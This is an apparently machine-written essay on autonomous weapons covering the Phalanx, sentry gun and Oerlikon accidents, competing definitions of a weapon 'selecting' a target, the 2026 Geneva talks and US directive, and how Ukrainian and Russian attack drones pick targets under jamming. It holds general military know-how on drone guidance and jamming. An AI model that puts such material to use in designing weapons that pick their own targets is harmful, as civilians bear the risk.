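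Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, its computer works out whether the projectile will hit the vehicle, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket-propelled grenade launched from 100 metres away at about 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. Nobody could approve a shot in that time, so the crew decides only whether to have Trophy switched on. That decision affects the safety of soldiers walking beside the tank, because the interception happens close to the vehicle.

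Iron Dome protects Israeli towns with interceptor missiles instead of a gun. It calculates where a rocket will land and can let it fall if it is headed for open ground. These rockets fly for longer than the weapons fired at a tank, which leaves more time for a human decision. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report describes an operator who receives a recommendation and must decide immediately whether to launch, so a person is in the loop but has very little time to disagree.

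All four systems shoot at objects, and people get hurt when they are inside, behind or underneath one. The same was true of Patriot missile batteries and the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Whether the guns count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition, but none has a target profile that describes a human.

### Sentry guns that aim at people

Some automatic guns are built to detect people. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin presented in 2006, is a machine gun with cameras and heat sensors, designed for the border with North Korea. It detects a person by movement, heat and shape. Its designers assumed that anyone who crossed a certain line in the demilitarised zone was an intruder, so the gun does not need to distinguish North Korean soldiers from other people.

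Sources have long disagreed about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a human order. In 2007 one of its engineers said that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the same press account described an automatic mode in which the gun could make that decision. In 2010, when South Korea was trying the guns out on the border, a company spokesman said that they could keep watch automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. These statements may describe different versions, or a function that the makers built and the army never enabled. It is reasonably well established that, in normal use, a soldier in a command post sees the alert, can speak to the intruder through the gun, and decides whether to shoot. There is no confirmed case of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone, with or without an order.

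Israel's Sentry Tech turrets are better documented. The army installed these remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border from about 2008 and linked them to cameras and other sensors. A soldier in a control room watches the video and presses a button to fire, and Israeli press reports have credited these soldiers with killing people near the fence. Human Rights Watch noted that officers had spoken of eventually removing the human from this process, but soldiers fired the guns in the reported shootings. In 2022 the army installed other turrets in the West Bank, at Hebron and the al-Aroub refugee camp, which fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Soldiers also operate these remotely, with software that helps them follow a target.

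The argument from speed does not apply to sentry guns. Someone running towards a gun from 2 km away at 4 metres a second needs more than eight minutes to reach it, which gives a guard ample time to look at the picture, call out a warning and ask a superior. An army might still want automatic fire to save manpower, or because it expects an enemy to jam the link to the control room, but neither reason shows that a human decision is impossible.

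Unlike Phalanx, a sentry gun could also have a rule about when to spare a person. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. A gun instructed not to shoot someone in that posture would break a built-in rule if it did so, but it would break no rule of its own by shooting an intruder who kept walking.

### The bridge of the Iwo Jima

On 11 October 1989, two American ships were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone. Rounds or fragments from the gun struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

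The Navy initially said only that objects from El Paso's Phalanx had hit the two men. According to later accounts, the gun hit the drone as planned, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea because the system still classed it as a threat to El Paso. The Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. The crew had decided to run the exercise and had set up the gun for it, but by these accounts nobody specifically ordered the burst that killed Kirtley.

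The tests of speed and heading plausibly explain what happened. A damaged drone may still be approaching the ship and moving faster than the minimum speed, so it would still match the target profile. A person watching would see that the drone was falling and that another ship was behind it, but the gun uses neither fact to pick a target. The Iwo Jima was protected only if people kept it out of the line of fire, blocked the gun in advance from firing in that direction, or stopped the gun in time.

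### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions on Faylakah Island, off Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material used to decoy incoming missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

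The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports an estimate by the Missouri's former executive officer that four rounds struck the ship. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then, and all but one bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest cabin. The report records no casualties, so this was a near miss, with no injury of the kind the First Law forbids.

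Accounts differ on what led up to the burst. The Defense Department places it during an Iraqi attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after Gloucester had left. In that version, the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, mistook it for a missile launch, and gave a false warning. The Missouri's crew responded with chaff, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

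Neither account mentions an order to fire. The Jarrett's crew had put the gun in automatic mode, and the chaff triggered it. The Defense Department says that Phalanx "malfunctioned" but doesn't identify a fault. A malfunction would explain why the gun reacted to a chaff cloud, which drifts with the wind and should be too slow to pass the speed test. But a bundle of chaff moves much faster just after launch, and the gun may have detected it then. In that case Phalanx could have worked normally, and the mistake was to use automatic mode so close to a ship that was launching chaff.

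### The Yugiri and the A-6

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft on 4 June 1996, during a large naval exercise west of Hawaii. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots and 700 feet, towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the ship's crew was supposed to identify the aircraft, then find the target behind it and open fire with live ammunition. The gun hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

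Officials first suspected a mechanical failure in Phalanx, but the investigation attributed the accident to human error. It concluded that the Yugiri's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of range. He meant to hit the target the A-6 was towing, but Phalanx either locked onto the aircraft directly or picked up the target first and then followed the tow cable to the aircraft.

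American and Japanese officials disagreed about the length of that cable, which affects how much blame the officer deserves. The Americans said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, or 23 seconds at 340 knots (175 metres a second). With that gap, the officer could have waited until the A-6 had passed. The gun would then have discarded the departing aircraft as a target while the towed one was still approaching. A Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long, or about half a second of flight, which would have left almost no time when the target was in range and the aircraft was not. The investigation's conclusion makes much more sense with the American figure. If the Japanese figure was correct, the main error was planning the exercise that way.

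Phalanx could not tell an aircraft with two men in it from the object the aircraft was towing. Later versions have cameras that let a crew check what the gun is tracking, as The War Zone notes, and this reduces the danger.

### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

By far the deadliest of these accidents happened on land. On 12 October 2007, a South African air-defence battery was practising with eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The soldiers were firing at ground targets rather than aircraft when one gun suddenly swung to the left and fired along the line of the others, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

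The first reports described a robot out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that a "wildly swinging computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) suggested a software glitch as one possible cause. These early accounts are probably why people still cite Lohatla as a case of a robot killing its operators.

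The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The guns stood 20 metres apart in a straight line, all facing the same way. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which soldiers aim the gun at a target and then clamp the barrels in position. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in less than a second. Because the gun was at the end of the line, one burst could hit the crews of all the others.

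Even the length of the burst is uncertain. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes the minister as saying that the 15 to 20 shots took one eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 rounds a second from one barrel, but a barrel of this type fires about nine. A later report put the burst at eight shells in two seconds. By either account, the gun did not fire the hundreds of shells that the early press accounts reported.

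An army board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, concluded that the cause was mechanical. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the board found a broken pin between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the lever that selects hand or motor control. The same kind of pin had failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army examined its 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. The board recommended redesigning the gun and inspecting every one before further training.

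In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) reports that the police reached the same conclusion and that both investigations ruled out software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He said the available information suggested that the crew had not fitted end-stops, which physically prevent the gun from turning outside a safe arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power.

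The mechanical explanation is much better supported than the software one. The sheared pins are physical evidence, and the army found them in guns that had not killed anyone. The computer also had little to do in manual mode, and no one has identified a particular software fault. The army had a reason to prefer a conclusion that blamed a foreign manufacturer and cleared its own soldiers, so Young's objection is worth taking seriously. But his objection is consistent with the mechanical explanation, because a broken connection could have made the gun swing and, with the end-stops missing, nothing would have stopped it.

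At Lohatla, the crew had started firing at a target up to 2 km away when a broken part pointed the barrels at their colleagues. The gun did not select a target itself. In its electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew has set, so more automation might have prevented the deaths, unless the broken part would also have stopped the computer from controlling the barrels.

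### No category for a person

Neither the Phalanx that killed Kirtley nor the Oerlikon that killed the nine soldiers at Lohatla could represent a human being. The Phalanx's computer was tracking a drone, and its calculations did not include the men on the Iwo Jima's bridge, even as an unidentified object. The Oerlikon was not tracking anything. Uber's software did have a category for pedestrians, but failed to put Elaine Herzberg in it.

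The deaths are forbidden outcomes, but it is hard to find a rule against harming people that either gun broke. The nearest equivalent is a limit on where the barrels may point, such as a blocked direction on a ship or an end-stop on land. Like the fence around the robot that killed Kenji Urada, such a limit protects people only if someone has worked out beforehand where they will be and has put the limit in place.

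A gun could choose to harm a person only if it could detect that a person was there. Of the guns in this section, only sentry guns can do that, and in every sentry-gun shooting reported so far, a soldier pressed the button to fire.

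## What it means for a weapon to select its own target

Whether Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it means to select a target. The gun's computer picks which incoming object to shoot at, but people decided beforehand that it should shoot at fast objects heading for the ship. People use "select" for both, which causes much of the dispute over which weapons choose their own targets.

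### The main definitions

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. As Outlook India explains, a person activates the weapon, and it then strikes whatever its sensors match to a target profile. The ICRC adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. One can therefore test whether a weapon is autonomous by asking the user, just before activation, what it will hit. If the user can describe only the kind of thing it will hit, the weapon is autonomous.

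The US Defense Department's "select and engage" definition comes from its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. A weapon meets the definition even if an operator can watch and override it. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

The directive also has a category of *semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets" or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These weapons may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, and steer themselves to the one the operator picks. So the two categories differ almost entirely in who selects the target.

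British military doctrine used to define autonomy much more narrowly. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition, which it kept in similar form in 2017, required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide for itself how to bring about the desired result. A commander might tell such a system to keep the enemy from crossing a river overnight, and let it decide whether to destroy a bridge, block a road or do nothing. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those other governments used.

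Scholars are just as divided. In 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro proposed a low threshold, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can initiate lethal force without a specific, conscious and deliberate human decision. The physicist Mark Gubrud also sets a low threshold, including weapons that can release lethal force without a human supervisor's decision or confirmation. In 2015, Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of war, set a high threshold, under which an autonomous weapon must make its own firing decisions and also be able to learn, adapting how it works as its surroundings change.

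A bill in the US Congress, S.4697, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. The "or" means that a missile could qualify even if a pilot aimed it at a particular aircraft, because the missile engages the target by itself. If the bill said "and" instead, the missile would not qualify, because the pilot selected the target.

### A class of target and a particular target

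In the earlier example of a depot with a gun bolted to its gate, the guard can select a lorry on his screen for the gun to shoot, or he can set the gun to shoot any lorry that comes through after midnight. Either way, a person has decided that lorries are to be shot, but in the second case he has chosen only a class of target, and the gun identifies which individual lorries belong to it. If a bakery van arrives at two in the morning and the gun shoots it, the guard never decided to shoot that particular van.

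When an army says its people always choose the targets, it may mean only that they choose the class of target. Critics who say a weapon selected its own target usually mean that nobody chose the particular person or object it hit, so both claims can be true of the same strike.

The law professor Aurel Sari examines this distinction in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Selection in a modern military is a long process. Staff officers decide which kinds of target to consider, locate candidates, check the intelligence, judge whether each candidate is a lawful target, rank them, and confirm that the object in view is the one they approved. Because people always do some of this, Sari thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks they complete before activating the weapon and which they leave to the machine.

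His main example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Harpy targets radars, and a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is, or whether there is one. The drone circles, compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off its attack.

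People decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be. Harpy gathers information on each emitter, assesses the match and picks out the one it will destroy. Sari calls this last task "individuation". People and machine divide the work in the same way with Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided weapon with a camera, but the machine does more of it. It compares the camera's images with features it has learned from examples of the target type, and these are only proxies for the features that make a target lawful.

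Whether a person or the machine picks the particular target matters legally because the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object. An attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van. If the machine picks the object, nobody can finish verifying it at the time of launch, because it has not yet been chosen.

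The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful. It therefore wants tight limits on target types, areas and durations. Sari objects that the ICRC also expects attackers to keep gathering and checking information during an attack, and that only the machine can do this once it is searching by itself.

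Sari is surely right about who does the work after launch. But the ICRC's approach can still succeed where almost everything that might match the target profile is a lawful target, as with missiles over an empty stretch of sea. There, choosing the class of target carefully is nearly as good as checking each object. The approach works much worse for vehicles in a town. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops can be a lawful target, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

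Sari sees three ways to deal with checks that have to happen after launch. The weapon could hand control back to a person, which takes time. It could make the legal judgements itself, which current systems cannot do when they involve weighing civilian harm against military gain. Or it could break off the attack whenever such a judgement is needed, which is technically the easiest option but would make the weapon useless in many places where armies want to use it.

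Class and individual also shade into each other. If there is only one bridge over a river, an order to hit "any bridge on this river" picks out that bridge. How many other objects could match depends on how much ground the weapon searches. Suppose it flies at speed $v$ for a time $t$, scanning a strip of width $w$, and that other objects of the chosen class are scattered at random with density $\rho$. The expected number of them it will come across is

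$$n = \rho w v t$$

and the chance that it comes across none is $e^{-n}$.

Suppose there is one matching vehicle for every 10 square kilometres. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and switches on its seeker for the last five seconds, scanning a strip 200 metres wide, covers 0.3 square kilometres. It has about a 97% chance of meeting no matching vehicle other than the one its operator intended. For a drone that flies at 25 m/s for half an hour and scans a strip 400 metres wide, covering 18 square kilometres, that chance is about 17%. The missile's operator has very nearly picked a particular vehicle, but the drone's operator has left that choice to the drone, even if both typed in the same description. These numbers are only illustrative, because real vehicles travel in groups and keep to roads.

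### Six weapons under each definition

The table applies the wording of each definition to the same six weapons. The last column uses the characterisation that a group of government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026. The entries are readings of the definitions, not official rulings.

| Weapon | ICRC | US directive | Older British doctrine | Asaro and Gubrud | Roff | Geneva group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
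| Anti-personnel land mine | Yes | Excluded | No | Yes | No | Borderline |
| Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone locked onto a designated vehicle | No | No | No | Borderline | No | Borderline |
| Drone sent to search an area for a class of vehicle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline | Yes |

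Despite the arguments over wording, the ICRC, the Defense Department, the two scholars with low thresholds and the Geneva group all classify Harpy, Phalanx and the searching drone as autonomous. The older British doctrine excludes all six weapons, and Roff's definition excludes at least five. Under either of these two definitions, the answer to whether an autonomous weapon has killed someone will almost certainly be no, however many people weapons like these kill.

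A pressure mine's target profile is a single measurement, the weight on its plate. Whoever lays the mine doesn't know who will step on it or when, so it meets the ICRC's test for an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The US directive expressly excludes mines. Without that exclusion, one could argue that the directive covers them, because a mine selects and engages its victims after someone has armed it.

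In Geneva, the difficulty is whether a pressure plate can "identify" or "select" anything. It seems odd to say that it can, but Phalanx's profile is also just a handful of numbers, and it is hard to say how many measurements a device needs before matching becomes selecting. The ICRC's working paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC evidently sees the two kinds of weapon as posing a similar problem.

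The entry for the heat-seeking missile is "no" because the pilot has picked an aircraft and the missile only follows it. If a flare distracts the missile, it has missed the target the pilot selected. But some missiles can also lock onto a target after launch, so for them the answer depends on how the pilot uses them. If a pilot fires one into a cloud that might contain several aircraft, the pilot has chosen only a class of target, and the missile determines which aircraft it will hit.

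The US directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view. That rule is sensible for a seeker that is on for five seconds, but it becomes harder to justify as the search gets longer. Gubrud objected in 2015 that the semi-autonomous category could include long-range missiles that search for a ship and recognise it by themselves.

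An air force using Harpy could try to avoid the American label "autonomous" by calling "the air-defence radars in this valley" a specific target group that its officers have selected. That may be fair if the officers know which radars are there, but otherwise they have selected only a type of target and an area.

The ICRC's test depends on what the user knows and chooses, so on a natural reading, a shot that a Phalanx operator approves in manual mode is not an autonomous strike. The Geneva group's characterisation would appear to cover the gun even in manual mode, because it depends on what a system can do.

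In last-mile autonomy, a person picks a vehicle on a screen and software steers the drone through its final approach. Ukraine's defence ministry described a similar arrangement for its newer interceptor drones, according to Outlook India. The operator selects an incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor carries out most of the interception itself.

The case is difficult if the target disappears behind a building and three similar vehicles come out the other side, because the software then has to determine which one the operator meant. The operator deliberately decided to strike, which meets Asaro's requirement, but the machine may have made the choice that determined who died. The answer in the Geneva column is uncertain because it depends on what the software is capable of. Software that can find a lost vehicle again can perhaps also find one that nobody has designated,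 and then the drone might be covered even if its crew never uses it that way.

**The searching drone** is a close call only under Roff's definition. A drone with image recognition has usually finished learning before take-off, and it may change its route in flight without changing how it recognises targets. A drone that changed how it recognised targets using data it gathered over the battlefield would come much closer to what she meant. In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators reportedly directed it to the station and software picked the object to hit, which would place it somewhere between the last two rows.

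None of the "yes" entries establishes whether a machine has chosen to break a rule against harming people. Harpy picks out an individual radar, but only by matching a signal. The British doctrine and Roff's definition are poor guides to which weapons need regulating, but they come closer to describing a machine that could have decided otherwise.

### What the governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts led by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible agreement on "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

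Much of the drafting concerned the verbs in the definition. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) records that the working definition in July 2024 was a weapon system that can "select and engage" a target after activation. Whether to add "identify" before these words became one of the most debated issues at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the word was in the draft, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

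Adding verbs joined by "and" makes a definition narrower, because a weapon has to do everything on the list. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch worried that including "identify" might narrow the definition in this way. A government could argue, for instance, that its officers identify the targets when they write the target profile, so a drone that searches for matches is not autonomous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added a subparagraph to address this concern. In the version that Sari describes, a system counts as autonomous even if people have determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. Sari would still drop "identify", because he thinks selecting a target includes identifying it.

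At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the states debated the opposite exception, for weapons aimed at something a person has picked. The draft excluded systems where people determine a specific target or a "group of targets", and the chair suggested inserting "specific" before "group". The transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows several delegations asking for "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh's delegate explained that a specific group might be a category within which the weapon finds its own targets, whereas a person has picked each member of a group of specific targets.

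Ireland, supporting a Brazilian proposal, raised the concern that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The calculation for the searching drone supports this, and a fixed exception for "selected" targets does not account for it.

The chair kept his word order but put an interpretation on the record, according to a machine-made UN transcript of the last day. He said a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people give the weapon only a category, and it determines which objects in that category to attack, it still counts as autonomous. He also said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, so a system's purpose and primary function do not matter.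 The group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them.

This is the clearest official statement so far that choosing a class of targets is different from choosing a target. It has less force than a rule because it is a chair's explanation of a working characterisation in a non-binding document. Turkey's delegate said for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

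The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September, with 128 countries taking part in the agreement. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that the wording describes one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* reports that the adopted document was not immediately public.

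Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the characterisation but called the report as a whole "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing those references may matter more than the choice of verbs, because if people pick only the class of target, their control over who gets hurt depends on being able to predict what the weapon will match.

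The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and pointed to a call by 163 states for negotiations. Existing law still applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, but no treaty has rules written specifically for them.

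### The American directive and its revision

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons to reflect AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he also told the Pentagon in the memorandum to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, so the update was due in September. No revised directive appears to have been published by late November, so the 2023 version seems to be still in force.

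That version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The definition mainly determines which projects need an additional review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base against objects, such as Phalanx, are among the exceptions. Moving a weapon from "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous" can therefore spare its developers considerable scrutiny.

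Military planning is also moving towards more autonomy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage in which future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". By the directive's definition, Phalanx has done both for decades. The official's statement can be true only if Phalanx does not count as AI, which is a good reason for a definition that doesn't mention AI.

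That is probably the best argument for keeping the Pentagon's present definition. It depends on what a weapon does, so it covers a 1980 gun and a 2026 drone equally well, and engineers can't escape it by arguing that their software is too simple to be intelligent. It also covers weapons that a person supervises, which a definition based on full independence might miss. Its central phrase, "select and engage", is close to the ICRC's wording and to the language agreed in Geneva, and the Pentagon has built its review process around it. Changing the definition also carries a political risk, because the officials rewriting the directive have orders to speed up the adoption of AI and could easily end up with a narrower one. Noah Tan argues for restraint in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), though he thinks the definitions need an update.

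The case for changing the directive begins with the phrase "specific target groups", which can mean three tanks that an officer has seen or all the tanks in a district. The directive sets no limit on time or area that would distinguish the two. In 2012 few weapons could search for long enough to make this a serious problem, but cheap drones with image recognition now can. On some drones, a software update may also now be enough to go from following a vehicle that an operator has marked to hunting for similar vehicles, so a weapon that reviewers approved as semi-autonomous could become autonomous overnight.

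Another complaint is that the directive can treat an operator as having selected a target when software proposed it and the operator approved it after a brief look. Changing the definition of an autonomous weapon would not do much about this, because the problem is the quality of the operator's decision.

The vagueness about groups is easier to fix. The Pentagon could keep "select and engage" in its definition and add that an operator selects a target only by picking out the particular object or objects to be struck. It could also limit how long and how far the weapon may search before that selection expires. The Geneva chair's interpretation already includes the first requirement. Under these rules, Harpy and the searching drone would still be autonomous, and the heat-seeking missile would still be semi-autonomous. If a drone lost sight of its vehicle for ten minutes, a person would have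 to pick out the vehicle again.

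## Drones reported to have chosen their targets

Since 2020, three reports have each described a drone that may have picked its own target and killed someone. They come from Libya, from the front near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, and from Zaporizhzhia. In the most common kind of drone attack without a pilot steering, a person still picks the target, so judging each report requires working out how the drone was operating.

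### Three ways to control an attack drone

In remote piloting, the drone sends video to an operator, who steers it by radio all the way to the target. If the link fails, the attack usually fails too.

In last-mile autonomy, the operator flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it. Software then looks for the marked object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. From that point the drone no longer needs its link to the operator. Forces News describes this terminal phase as the last 500 metres. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that onboard recognition software allows drones to lock on from up to 2 km away. At 25 metres a second, a drone would steer itself for 20 seconds over 500 metres and 80 seconds over 2 km.

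In area search, the crew loads a route and a program before launch, without marking a particular target. The program has been trained on many pictures of a class of object, such as trucks or fuel tanks. When the drone arrives, the program typically draws a box around each object it recognises and scores how well it fits the class, and the drone dives at an object with a high enough score. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the computer compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

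| | Remote piloting | Last-mile autonomy | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the particular target | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Who steers the final approach | Operator | Software | Software |
| How long the drone needs a radio link | Until impact | Until the operator has marked the target | Not at all after launch |
| Last chance for the crew to stop the attack | Just before impact | When the link fails | Launch, if the drone has no link |

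A drone that flies without a link also has to find its way, often where jamming has made satellite navigation useless. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of one solution. The drone's camera scans roads, rivers and terrain, and its computer compares them with satellite pictures loaded before take-off to work out its position.

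A camera and a computer in the wreckage are not enough to show that a drone was searching for a target, because a drone that navigates by camera to fixed coordinates carries much the same equipment.

### Why jamming pushes both armies towards area search

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with noise on the same frequency. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of distance. If the operator transmits with power $P_O$ from a distance $D$, and the jammer transmits with power $P_J$ from a distance $d$, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is roughly

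$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_O}\left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^2$$

If the jammer and the operator's transmitter are equally powerful and the operator is 10 km from the drone, the jamming is four times as strong as the operator's signal when the drone is 5 km from the jammer. It is 25 times as strong at 2 km and 400 times as strong at 500 metres. Real links can resist some of this by changing frequency or using directional antennas, but a jammer beside a likely target still disrupts the link most during the final approach, when a remote pilot most needs the video.

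Last-mile autonomy solves this problem only if the operator has found a target before losing the video. If jamming cuts the video 3 km out, the operator may have nothing to mark. A drone that can search by itself does not have this weakness and, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out, does not reveal its operator's position by radio.

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Russian and Ukrainian armies want AI drones partly to reduce their reliance on human operators and to resist jamming.

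Jamming makes area search attractive, but either army could keep a person choosing each target if it accepted shorter range, heavier drones or higher costs. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2025 it also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it came to rely on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026.

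Onboard software is also cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a target-lock module from $150. The firm claims the module adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and multiplies its hit rate by two to five. If so, the cost per hit falls by at least 40% (for a drone that costs 20% more and hits twice as often) and at most 78%. These are the seller's figures, but they help explain why last-mile autonomy spread so quickly. Area search can use the same camera and computer, so the extra cost of adding it may be mostly software.

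### Ukraine's figures and its stated policy

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful Ukrainian strikes using AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. The announcement gives no starting number, so the increase could be from dozens or from thousands. It also reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets.

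The ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, had tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies met the passing standard of at least two hits in three attempts.

This is a fairly lenient test of reliability. If a drone hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, it passes with probability

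$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.7$ that is 78%, so we would expect about five or six passes out of seven from drones that miss three times in ten. The announcement also describes only one target vehicle at a time. With a single vehicle in view, a drone following the vehicle its pilot meant would behave the same way as one attacking any vehicle it recognised.

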